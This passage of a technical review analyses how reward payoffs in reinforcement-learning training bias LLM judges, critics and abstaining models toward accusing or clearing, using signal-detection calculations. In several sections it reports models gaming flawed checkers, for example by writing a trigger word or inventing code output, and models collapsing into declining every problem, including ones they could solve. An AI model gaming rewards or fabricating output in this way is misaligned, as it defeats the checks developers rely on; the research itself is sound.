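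Both the coupling and decision theory predict this result. If every training item is faulty and accusing earns more reward than clearing, the best policy is to accuse every time. The result comes from a single run of 30 steps, but the drop is far too large to be sampling noise.

### Paying too much for accusations

The coupling also works in the other direction, so a large reward for proved accusations makes the judge readier to accuse sound programs. Updates from sound programs counteract this, but above some ratio the updates from faulty programs outweigh them. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate this limit at about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models, based on the couplings they measured before training. The hit rate rises from the start only above about 2.1, so almost no ratio achieves this without also raising false accusations.

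Each code model had one training run at a ratio of 2 and another at a ratio of 3. At a ratio of 2, the share of sound programs that the coder called correct went from 80% before training to 79% after 100 steps, and Phi's share went from 74% to 78%. At a ratio of 3, the coder's share fell to 13% and Phi's to 30% earlier in training, and by step 100 they had recovered only to 45% and 52%.

The table shows the rates at the last evaluation, after 100 steps except where noted. d′ and c are calculated from those rates. The last column gives the c that would earn the most reward at that d′ if the judge applied the reward's threshold, 1/x, to an equal mix of faulty and sound programs. None of these three columns comes from the paper.

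| Judge and payoff ratio | Accuses faulty | Accuses sound | d′ | c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, before training | 66% | 20% | 1.25 | +0.21 | |
| Coder, 1.25 | 39% | 3% | 1.60 | +1.08 | +0.87 |
| Coder, 2 | 74% | 21% | 1.45 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Coder, 3 | 93% | 55% | 1.35 | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Phi, before training | 65% | 26% | 1.03 | +0.13 | |
| Phi, 1.25 (200 steps) | 49% | 6% | 1.53 | +0.79 | +0.91 |
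| Phi, 1.6 | 58% | 14% | 1.28 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Phi, 2 | 66% | 22% | 1.18 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Phi, 3 | 87% | 48% | 1.18 | −0.54 | −0.59 |

The payoff ratio mainly changes how readily the judges accuse. Across the coder's three trained runs, c, which measures bias toward one verdict, varies by nearly 1.9, while d′, which measures the ability to tell the two cases apart, varies by only 0.25. This shift may not show up in accuracy. On the balanced test set, Phi's accuracy was 69.5% both before training and after training at a ratio of 3, but its false-accusation rate rose from 26% to 48%.

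The trained judges also ended up fairly close to the best criterion for their reward, so the false accusations at a ratio of 3 probably come at least partly from the reward itself. With that reward, accusing has the higher expected reward whenever a program has more than a one-in-three chance of being faulty, so a judge that can't tell faulty programs from sound ones well will accuse many sound ones. The coupling helps explain why the judges accused even more sound programs early in training and then partly recovered.

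This agreement is only rough. Every code run used one seed, some were still changing when training ended, and s rose slightly along the way, which shifts the best threshold. In a longer run at a ratio of 3, the judge might have made fewer false accusations as it got better at separating the classes.

On the logic task, high ratios did little harm to the other class. Every run with b = 0.6 still answered "derivable" on at least 97.5% of derivable items. A correct answer on those items earns about 1, well above b, so high ratios shift their verdicts less, and the estimated ceiling is near 4. A designer could get the same result on code only by rewarding correct clearances more than incorrect ones, which requires information about the label.

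### Why some judges recovered below the threshold

Some runs with starting ratios slightly below 1 survived because their evidence improved. The checker rewards only valid evidence, so training raises s. If s gets high enough while the judge still accuses fairly often, accusing becomes the better verdict and the hit rate recovers. If accusations disappear first, the collapse is permanent. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the rise in s and the loss of accusations.

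A control experiment tested this by making the reward independent of the evidence. Accusing a faulty item earned the reward r at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting value of s. The average reward was therefore the same at the start, but better evidence did not increase it.

In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold on the logic task, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed. Of the nine with a real checker, five survived, two ended in between and two collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, hit rates in all four runs with a real checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85%. By then s had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the current ratio to 1.06 or 1.07.

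Bottman and Oblomkov compared each accusation with how often the original model had proved the same item, to check whether s rose because judges accused only when the proof was easy. Of the 12-point difference in validity at the end of training, about 11 points came from better evidence and about 1 from easier items.

The checker had a real but small effect. On the two-level task, it lowered the threshold from 1 to somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95. On the three-level task at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction before the runs finished that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but they ended at 20–47%, while the random-payment runs ended near zero.

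### Paying generously first

This suggests that the designer could start with a large reward for proved accusations, so that the judge keeps practising and s rises, and then lower the reward to the target level. Lowering it should be safe once the new ratio, computed with the judge's improved s, is above 1.

On the two-level task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, measured with the original s. The hit rate stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps. For a model that had received random rewards while the ratio was 3, the hit rate fell to 29% after the same cut, then recovered to 83%.

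The schedule mattered more on the three-level task. Three runs used sharpening as the generous phase, then cut to a ratio that was 0.92 for the original model. Their hit rate never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. For models trained at that ratio from the start, the hit rate dropped to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. All three scheduled runs began from the same sharpened model, so they don't show how much the result depends on the sharpening phase.

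They tried the schedule only on the logic task. On code, a generous phase at a ratio of 3 would have produced many false accusations, and nobody knows whether the later cut would remove them. A ratio close to 2 looks like a safer starting point for such a judge.

### The distinction survives inside a collapsed model

A judge that clears everything might have lost the ability to recognize faults, or it might have stopped reporting them. Bottman and Oblomkov tried to determine which had happened using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe to the two-level logic model before reinforcement learning, where the probe classified 99% of held-out items correctly, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

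The probe still ranked the two classes well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 (chance is 0.5). But the scores of underivable items had moved toward "derivable", and at the original cutoff the probe misclassified 55–98% of them.

So the collapse moved the items relative to the cutoff but left the classes mostly separate. Inside the model, this corresponds to a large change in c with little change in d′. It also suggests that a collapsed judge may be able to recover without being taught to recognize faults again. The evidence covers one model family, one task and a probe at one position in the text, so it may not apply to judging code whose faults take several steps of reasoning to find.

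### When the guaranteed option is not to answer

Other researchers have studied the same payoff structure with a guaranteed reward for declining to answer. In their setting, the designer wants the model to take the guaranteed reward, but only on questions it would get wrong.

In Bottman and Oblomkov's math condition, a right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. Adding λ to every reward gives the form used above, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The model was right 70.1% of the time, so the predicted threshold was a penalty of 2.34. In both runs at four times that penalty, the model declined at least 99% of problems, including every problem the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. At 1.25 times the threshold, the model still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy rose enough during training to make answering worthwhile.

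When the model declines problems it could reliably solve, it does worse than the reward requires. The trivia models that Che and colleagues trained did this too. Their 7-billion-parameter model collapsed even though it initially answered only 51% of the questions it could get right, so a model doesn't have to start out overconfident to collapse.

The collapse can also be temporary. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise in declined puzzles as the model learning where to decline. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the outcome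 depended on whether the model's answers improved before it stopped giving them, which a random-payment control could test.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, varied the guaranteed reward. In their maze task, a small network received 1 for reaching the goal, a fixed reward for going to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. When the safe square's reward was 0.1, the network stopped going there. At 0.2, close to its starting success rate, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and above, it quickly learned to go only to the safe square.

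If the starting success rate was about 0.2, these rewards correspond to payoff ratios of about 2, 1 and at most 0.67, so the results fit the single-item comparison. Language models collapsed in the same way. A 1.7-billion-parameter model declined every math training problem when declining earned 0.4, and a 4-billion-parameter model playing Minesweeper with a reward of 0.5 for declining never finished a game or hit a mine.

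Arora and colleagues attribute the collapse to the vanishing training signal in a model that nearly always takes one option. This is compatible with Bottman and Oblomkov's account, because the payoff comparison determines which option the model moves toward and the vanishing signal explains why it gets stuck on that option.

A natural remedy is to keep the guaranteed reward below the model's current success rate throughout training, which holds the average ratio above 1. Arora and colleagues tried this on mathematics, and both models eventually stopped declining problems. The 4-billion-parameter model declined about 30% of problems at first but almost none after step 850, and by the end about 57% of its training answers were wrong. An average ratio above 1 can therefore prevent a collapse into always declining and still allow a collapse into always answering. For a judge, the equivalent would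 be a run in which accusing earns more reward on average than clearing, and the judge eventually stops clearing anything.

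## Does paying for evidence make judges accuse more often?

Bottman and Oblomkov's code judges accused more programs as the reward for a proved bug rose, but that reward did not depend on the true label. Developers who know the label usually reward the correct verdict and add a bonus for evidence. The few experiments with such rewards mostly show the shift that the threshold rule predicts. Judges accuse more readily when a correct accusation can earn more than a correct clearance, or when a mistaken accusation is penalized less than a missed fault. But none of these experiments compares two judges that differ only in an evidence bonus. The papers report no thresholds or signal-detection indices, so the ones below are new calculations from the published rewards and error rates.

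### A fact-checker that must name the error

Yuan and colleagues trained their fact-checking judge with a reward that it can mostly earn whichever verdict it gives. Matching parts of the claim to the source carries 0.30 of the weight, reasoning steps carry another 0.30 and format carries 0.10. These components mainly depend on whether the required fields exist and have a reasonable length. An answer with good reasoning but the wrong verdict earns about 0.63, while one with the right verdict but poor reasoning earns about 0.28.

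The verdict affects the label mark, the diagnosis mark (each with a weight of 0.15) and the confidence term. The first two give these payoffs, assuming the judge fills in a diagnosis when it accuses and leaves it blank when it clears:

| | Unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Clear | 0 | 0.30 |

A is 0.30 and B is 0.255, so the threshold for accusing is 0.46 by Elkan's rule. If the judge always states a confidence of 0.85, the confidence term adds 0.2125 to both A and B, which raises the threshold to 0.48. The reward therefore favors accusing only slightly.

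The main test set, ClearFacts, has 1,590 claims, and the sources support 54% of them. The first two rows of the table are published rates, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| False accusations, share of supported claims | 31.8% | 35.9% |
| Missed faults, share of unsupported claims | 38.5% | 25.4% |
| Share of all claims accused | 46% | 54% |
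| Share of accusations that are right | 62% | 64% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| c | +0.09 | −0.15 |

The judge became both more skilled (d′) and readier to accuse (c). If only d′ had changed, false accusations would have fallen to about 27% and missed faults to about 34%. The shift in c lowered missed faults by another 8 points and raised false accusations by about 8 points. So the gain in accuracy came from skill, but the shift in c accounts for most of the fall in missed faults and all of the rise in false accusations. The changes in d′ and c are both larger than sampling error, though they come from a single training run.

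A threshold of 0.46, though close to neutral, can change many verdicts here because the judge is weak and therefore finds many claims doubtful. With equal classes and a d′ of 1.02, the reward-maximizing criterion under the label and diagnosis marks is −0.16. At that criterion, a judge would accuse 75% of unsupported claims and 36% of supported ones, almost exactly the trained judge's rates. Including the confidence term moves the criterion to −0.09 and the rates to 73% and 34%. The reward asymmetry is therefore large enough to explain the judge's tilt toward accusation.

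The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes about 350 training steps were enough to reach the best operating point, and that a criterion learned on the training claims carries over to a different test set. The judge also started slightly reluctant to accuse, so even a neutral reward should have lowered c by about 0.09.

### Competing explanations for the fact-checker's tilt

Yuan and colleagues also blame the diagnosis mark, but for a different reason. An accusation can earn the mark in two parts, the error type and the fix, while a clearance earns it in one. They argue that this gives accusations more "reward surface" and makes an uncertain judge more likely to accuse. In one example, the judge rejected a claim that a policy was meant to reduce emissions, labeling it scope inflation because the source referred to lowering greenhouse gas output.

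The imbalance arises because a needless diagnosis on a supported claim still gets 30% of the mark. If it got no credit, A and B would both be 0.30 and the threshold would be 0.5. The full mark is 0.15 for either verdict, and splitting it into two parts doesn't change its average value.

An appendix to the same paper lists the confidence term as another cause because the term adds more reward for a right verdict than it subtracts for a wrong one. But the term applies equally to accusations and clearances, and at a fixed confidence it moves the threshold toward neutral.

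Format errors could also have contributed. Before GRPO, 28% of the judge's answers were malformed, compared with less than 1% afterwards. The paper's example of a malformed answer is a bare "Attributable" (a clearance) with no alignment or reasoning. If most malformed answers were clearances, training the judge to write complete answers could have made it accuse more even without a diagnosis mark. The published rates add up to 100% within each class, so they either leave out the malformed answers or count any labels found in them. Either way, the earlier rates are less reliable than the later ones.

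The tendency to accuse is also less clear on other test sets. After GRPO, the judge accused 48.5% of the claims in a sample from FEVER, 52% from TruthfulQA and 55.5% from HaluEval. About half of the claims in each sample were unsupported. The judge's small loss on HaluEval came almost entirely from accepting unsupported claims, according to Yuan and colleagues' analysis of failures. They nevertheless attribute the loss to too many accusations on a set where most claims are supported, although their sample was evenly split.

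No ablation settles whether rewarding evidence makes judges accuse more often. Yuan and colleagues varied the weight of the label and diagnosis marks relative to the rest of the reward, but always changed the two together and reported only F1 and measures of structure. Isolating the effect would require a training run without the diagnosis mark, with error rates reported for each class.

### Critics rewarded for better revisions

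A judge's evidence can also earn reward indirectly, through how another model uses it. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to critique answers to mathematics problems. An actor model answers a question, the critic labels the answer right or wrong and comments on it, and the actor then revises. Here a wrong answer corresponds to the faulty item, and useful criticism to the evidence.

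Xi and colleagues first tried three rewards that depend only on whether the actor's answers are right before and after the critique:

| Reward | Wrong, then right | Right, then right | Wrong, then wrong | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Correction reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, the rewards for final correctness and for change in correctness made the critics conservative, and the actor spoiled fewer right answers but did not repair many more wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic aggressive. The actor then repaired more wrong answers, but the critic did little to stop it from spoiling right ones. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on one class of answers and got worse on the other, as one would expect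 from a tilt toward one verdict. These results come from training curves for one model on one dataset, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

Xi and colleagues suggest that the rewards neglect the critic's ability to judge because they depend on the actor's answers. The threshold rule gives a more specific explanation. Suppose the actor keeps its answer when the critic clears it. When the critic accuses it, the actor repairs a wrong answer with probability u and spoils a right one with probability v. Under the reward for final correctness, accusing a wrong answer gains u and accusing a right answer loses v. The threshold is

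$$\frac{v}{u+v}$$

The correction reward multiplies the loss by 0.2, so the threshold becomes

$$\frac{0.2v}{u+0.2v}$$

If accusations repair 30% of wrong answers and spoil 50% of right ones, the critic should accuse when the probability that an answer is wrong exceeds 0.625 under the first reward, or 0.25 under the correction reward. The first threshold is above one half because the actor spoils right answers more easily than it repairs wrong ones. For any values of u and v, the correction reward lowers the odds of error needed for an accusation by a factor of five.

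The reward for change in correctness has the same threshold as the reward for final correctness, because the two differ only by a number that depends on the original answer, which the critic can't affect. This would explain why both rewards made critics conservative.

The aggressive behavior may also depend on the algorithm. For their main runs, Xi and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each sample's reward with the average of the others. The original GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards. For any one original answer, the correction reward has only two possible values, either 0 and 1 or 0 and 0.2, so this division would cancel the factor of five. A critic trained with the original GRPO might be no more aggressive under the correction reward than under the others, but Xi and colleagues did not test this.

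### Teaching the verdict first

Their remedy has two stages of 500 steps each. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the actor does next. The second stage adds the reward for final correctness, keeps the verdict reward at a lower weight, and penalizes drift from the first-stage critic.

The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter critic on MATH (competition problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward a critic based only on the actor's results.

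| Critic | MATH: verdicts right | MATH: revised answers right | AQuA: verdicts right | AQuA: revised answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 66.5% | 44.2% | 62.0% | 46.5% |
| Retroformer | 65.1% | 44.5% | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% | 62.2% | 53.5% |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
| Second stage only | 79.7% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% |
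| Both, but no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% | 53.5% |
| Both, with the correction reward in the second | 82.0% | 47.7% | 68.4% | 54.7% |

Rewarding only the actor's results barely improved the critics' verdicts. On MATH, the actor's first answers were right 36.9% of the time, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right 63.1% of the time. Retroformer and CTRL scored only a few points higher. Training with both stages raised verdict accuracy 16 points above supervised tuning.

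The direct reward for verdicts seems to matter more than the order of the stages. The second stage alone, which includes that reward, brought verdict accuracy to 79.7% on MATH. When a second stage without the verdict reward and drift penalty followed a full first stage, verdict accuracy on AQuA returned to 61.6%, about the same as after supervised tuning.

With the verdict reward in place, even the correction reward did little harm. This agrees with the threshold rule, because a verdict reward adds the same amount to A and B and so pulls the threshold toward 0.5. With the same invented repair and spoiling rates, a verdict reward weighted 0.2 raises the correction reward's threshold from 0.25 to 0.375, and one weighted 0.9 raises it to 0.45, assuming the critic's stated verdict determines whether the actor revises. The paper gives the weight as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix.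 However, verdict accuracy alone can't show how much tilt remained.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide whether to revise its own answer after criticism, using rewards that favor keeping the answer. The reward is 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong, and −1 for spoiling a right answer. With the same repair and spoiling rates as before, the model should revise only when its answer is at least 71% likely to be wrong. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, though some of that gain may come from a separately trained module that chooses the final answer.

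### When the check passes bad evidence

So far, the calculations for evidence bonuses have assumed that evidence against a sound item never passes the check. Suppose instead that it passes with probability e, and that the judge earns the bonus w whenever its evidence passes, even if the accusation is false. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{1-we}{2+w(s-e)}$$

With w = 1 and s = 0.6, it falls as the check gets worse:

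| Chance that evidence against a sound item passes | Threshold for accusing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.385 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 |

In the last row, evidence passes equally often on faulty and sound items, so the bonus has the same effect as a reward of 0.6 for accusing with no check on the evidence. A designer who knows the labels can prevent this by giving the bonus only for correct accusations, which keeps the threshold at 0.385 however bad the check is.

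Rejecting good evidence has the opposite effect, because it lowers s, which moves the threshold closer to neutral. Two checks with the same overall error rate can therefore bias a judge by different amounts.

The risk that judges accuse too often is greater without labels. In Bottman and Oblomkov's scheme, accusing a sound program would earn er on average, where e is the reward for evidence that passes and r is the chance that evidence against a sound program passes. Clearing the program earns b. If e exceeds b/r, and evidence against faulty programs passes at least as often as evidence against sound ones, a judge earns the most by accusing every program.

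The chance e can also rise during training, because the judge may learn what the check accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of learning in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to solve arithmetic problems, using checkers with deliberate flaws. Some checkers made random errors, and others made systematic ones, such as accepting any answer within 10% of the right one or any answer that contained a certain word. The table gives each model's accuracy on new problems after training.

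| Checker used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
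| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false acceptances did far more damage than the other errors. Models can change their format to avoid a systematic rejection, but they have no reason to avoid a systematic acceptance. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, leaving the models little to learn from. The outcome also depended on which habit the models learned from the error. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up its output.

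Egashira and colleagues also compared a near-miss checker that accepted answers within a margin on either side of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers, yet training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo3. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker taught the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

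A check on a judge's evidence would also be one-sided if it accepted bad counterexamples but never bad arguments for correctness. This is only an analogy, because these models solved problems instead of judging answers, but it is a reason to measure a checker's false acceptances separately for each verdict rather than rely on its overall error rate.

Using a perfect checker every tenth step mostly restored learning when the flawed checker had only stalled it. When the flawed checker accepted the trigger word "python", a perfect checker was needed every second step to prevent a collapse. In another experiment, the checker accepted "python" only half the time, and the models stopped exploiting it.

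### Weak tests in practice

Errors in real checkers may do less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests. One version of the reward used a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, five times with each version, for 400 steps each time.

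The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the models trained with them did only 0.2 points worse on new tasks. Zhang puts the upper bound on that gap at 0.75 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat during training. These errors were often serious, since an audit confirmed that 48% of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs really were wrong.

The two studies differ in how easily a model can exploit the errors. A single word satisfied Egashira and colleagues' checker on every problem. Zhang found no such trick, and all 55 programs in the largest group of wrongly rewarded programs were different. Zhang also located the weak tests before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts correlated strongly with where the false rewards later occurred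 (rank correlation 0.80).

A judge's evidence check could resemble either case. Yuan and colleagues' check on the length of a fix is as easy to exploit as a keyword check. But their reward also depends on the true label, so a false accusation with a fix that passes earns only the 0.045 consolation reward. The same check would be much riskier if the reward relied on it alone.

### Partial credit for failed counterexamples

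A designer may also give partial credit for evidence that fails the check, to encourage attempts that come close. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a 4-billion-parameter model that refutes false theorems, each made by removing one assumption from a true theorem. The model gives a counterexample or writes NONE, and a program checks whether the counterexample satisfies the remaining assumptions and violates the conclusion.

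One theorem gives the minimal polynomial of √a + √b, the simplest polynomial equation the number satisfies. It assumes, among other things, that a is not a square. Without that assumption, a = 1 and b = 2 is a counterexample, because 1 + √2 satisfies a simpler equation than the one the theorem gives.

After supervised tuning, Zouak and colleagues trained the model with GRPO under two rewards:

| Answer to a false theorem | With partial credit | Sparse reward |
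|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Satisfies all assumptions, but the conclusion holds | 0.35 | 0 |
| Satisfies no assumption, and the conclusion holds | 0.10 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | 0 |

Over four runs, the two rewards produced similar shares of working counterexamples, 49% with partial credit and 46% with the sparse reward. But with the prompt used in training, the partial-credit models recognized 33% of true theorems as true, while the sparse-reward models recognized 66% and did better in every run.

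Partial credit seems to have made the model much readier to accuse, while leaving it about as good at telling true theorems from false ones. In the run with published abstention rates, the model trained with partial credit answered NONE to 2% of false theorems and recognized 34% of true ones. With the sparse reward, it answered NONE to 10% of false theorems and recognized 65% of true ones. If every answer other than NONE counts as an accusation, d′ (sensitivity) is about 1.7 under both rewards, while c (bias, where lower means readier to accuse) is −1.23 with partial credit and −0.44 with the sparse reward.

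Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, but their rewards also differ in how they treat NONE. A failed counterexample that satisfies every assumption earns 0.55 more than NONE. Partial credit accounts for 0.25 of that, and a penalty for writing NONE accounts for the other 0.30, so the penalty may have contributed more than the partial credit. A run with partial credit and no penalty would separate the two effects.

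The sparse reward also makes NONE the safer answer when the model has little chance of finding a counterexample, because an answer that the checking program can't parse loses 1 point. After supervised tuning, 18% of the model's answers couldn't be parsed. Choosing NONE means missing the counterexample when the theorem is false. For the theorem about √a + √b, the partial-credit model found the counterexample and the sparse-reward model wrote NONE.

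The training set contained no true theorems, so neither reward penalized false accusations. The prompt also matters. When Zouak and colleagues asked directly whether each true theorem was true or false, the partial-credit models were right 71% of the time and the sparse-reward models 75%. In one of the four runs, partial credit did better.

By its published formula, the sparse reward gives full marks to any object that breaks the conclusion, even if the object violates one of the assumptions. About 9% of the sparse-reward model's test answers broke the conclusion but violated an assumption. This flaw would matter more if the training set also included true theorems. Such an object may be easy to find for a true theorem, because the conclusion need not hold once an assumption fails. Unless the reward also took the label into account, it would then reward false accusations.

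## Does demanding evidence make judges clear more often?

A judge can usually clear a sound item without giving evidence, but a designer can require a correct accusation to identify the fault precisely. If both verdicts earn the same full reward, clearing is the easier way to earn it, and the threshold rule predicts that the judge will clear more of the doubtful items. Detectors of hallucinations and of software vulnerabilities came to clear more items during training. A code judge trained under a similar rule did not, probably because 85% of its training programs were faulty.

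### How a partly right accusation loses reward

Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained models to mark the passages of a text that its source doesn't support. Their data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written summaries, answers and articles in which human annotators marked such passages. A text is faulty if it contains at least one. On a sound text, the judge earns 1 for returning an empty list and 0 for marking anything. On a faulty text, its reward is the F1 score of the characters it marks:

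$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hallucinated characters marked}}{\text{all characters marked} + \text{all hallucinated characters}}$$

One article states that a restaurant offers catering services, which the source data don't mention. The phrase "catering services" has 17 characters, so the formula gives these rewards:

| Passage the judge marks | Reward |
|---|---|
| "catering services" | 1.00 |
| "catering" | 0.64 |
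| "takeout options, and catering services" | 0.62 |
| "takeout options" | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 |

On a faulty text, marking any phrase gives the right verdict, but only marking the exact phrase earns as much reward as an empty list does on a sound text. Marking the wrong phrase earns no more than missing the fault.

This reward works as a graded evidence gate in which s is the average F1 of accusations on faulty texts. If that average is 0.5, the threshold for accusing is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The average is probably much lower early in training. Before training, Su and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model marked only 12% of the hallucinated characters in the test texts, and its overall F1 was 16%.

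Su and colleagues also computed the advantages that GRPO would give to this model's answers. Clearances had a higher average advantage than accusations on all three kinds of text, even on articles written from structured data, where 69% of the training texts are faulty. The mix of classes doesn't explain the later drift either, because Su and colleagues gave faulty texts extra weight so that both classes counted equally in training.

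During GRPO training, precision stayed relatively high while recall gradually fell. Su and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which the model defaults to marking nothing. But both metrics are calculated over characters, so recall would also fall if the judge flagged just as many texts but marked shorter passages in them. These curves alone therefore don't show that its verdicts changed.

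### Verdicts on whole texts

*SOPO* trains a 4-billion-parameter model on the same collection with the same reward, and reports the missing verdicts, namely how often each version of the model judges a whole text unsound. One version was trained with GRPO and another with Su and colleagues' remedy, class-aware policy optimization (CAPO), which shrinks the advantages on sound texts. Both started from the same supervised checkpoint.

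The rates below follow from the published precision and recall, given the test set's 943 faulty and 1,757 sound texts. The signal-detection indices are calculated from those rates.

| Training | Accuses faulty texts | Accuses sound texts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 86% | 9% | 2.41 | +0.12 |
| GRPO | 80% | 6% | 2.42 | +0.35 |
| CAPO | 85% | 9% | 2.35 | +0.15 |
| SOPO | 82% | 6% | 2.47 | +0.32 |

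The GRPO judge calls texts faulty less readily than the supervised baseline does, and it is no better at telling faulty texts from sound ones. The difference in c is almost five times its approximate sampling error, while d′ is practically the same. The shift appears in all three kinds of text. The supervised baseline missed 29% of faulty summaries and the GRPO judge missed 40%. The corresponding shares were 23% and 31% for answers, and 6% and 9% for articles written from data.

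CAPO removed nearly all of this tilt, and the false accusations that GRPO had eliminated came back. A developer who looked only at F1 for whole texts would have missed the change, because the GRPO and CAPO judges both averaged 83.03% over ten test runs each.

These figures come from one training run per method, so some of the differences could be variation between runs. Still, the GRPO judge's verdicts shifted in the direction expected from the gate, and the CAPO judge's verdicts shifted back when the weight on sound texts fell.

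### Changing what a clearance earns

Su and colleagues point out that giving less reward for a correct clearance does not correct the imbalance in the original GRPO, because division by the standard deviation cancels the size of any two-level reward. CAPO therefore multiplies the advantages on sound texts by 0.5 after the division. In terms of Elkan's theorem, this has the same effect as halving the number of sound texts. Su and colleagues chose the factor on a validation set and report no results for other values.

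They also varied the reward itself across runs, using a version of GRPO that skips the division. A correct clearance earned 1, 0.5 or 0.1. These runs test the threshold rule more directly than a comparison of methods does, because they differ only in that one reward.

Suppose a judge gives eight answers about a faulty text and eight about a sound one, and half the answers in each group say the text is faulty. The four correct accusations earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their advantages add up to 1.0, which is the push toward accusing. The advantages of the four correct clearances add up to 2.0, which is the push toward clearing. The two pushes balance when two thirds of such texts are faulty. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which changes the pushes to 3.4 and 4.0 and lowers the balance point to 0.54. CAPO then halves the push toward clearing, which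 lowers the balance point to 0.37.

The next table lists these thresholds alongside the published results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Precision, recall and F1 are again measured by character and averaged over the three kinds of text.

| Training | Threshold in the example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division, clearance earns 1 | 0.67 | 64.1% | 45.8% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with division | 0.54 | 64.9% | 47.3% | 54.2% |
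| No division, clearance earns 0.5 | 0.50 | 62.2% | 49.4% | 54.7% |
| CAPO, factor 0.5 | 0.37 | 62.9% | 51.2% | 55.9% |
| No division, clearance earns 0.1 | 0.17 | 53.6% | 52.3% | 52.5% |

Recall rises at every step as the threshold falls. The invented scores affect the thresholds' values but mostly not their order. Because the model and data stay the same throughout, the rise in recall suggests that the payoffs cause at least part of the reluctance to mark faults. Cutting the reward for a clearance to a tenth raised recall by only 6.5 points, while precision fell by 10.5.

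Su and colleagues write that a larger reward for clearances increases recall, but their table for these runs shows that recall falls. They also blame the division for the tilt toward clearing, but in the worked example division makes the tilt smaller. Consistent with that, recall in the runs was slightly higher with the division than without it (47.3% against 45.8%). However, division does stop the designer from correcting the tilt by changing the size of the reward.

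Su and colleagues conclude that rescaling the reward can't solve the problem. The evidence is weak, because the run with a reward of 0.5 and no division scored slightly higher than GRPO and only 1.2 points below CAPO. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

CAPO applies the same factor to every answer about a text, so the advantages in each group still add up to zero. *SOPO* raises a separate objection to CAPO, that rescaling advantages after GRPO has centred them on zero can leave a nonzero sum and make training unstable. This objection holds only if the factor differs between answers in a group. When *SOPO* applied a penalty for extra attempts in this way, training became unstable around step 100.

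### Helping the judge find better evidence

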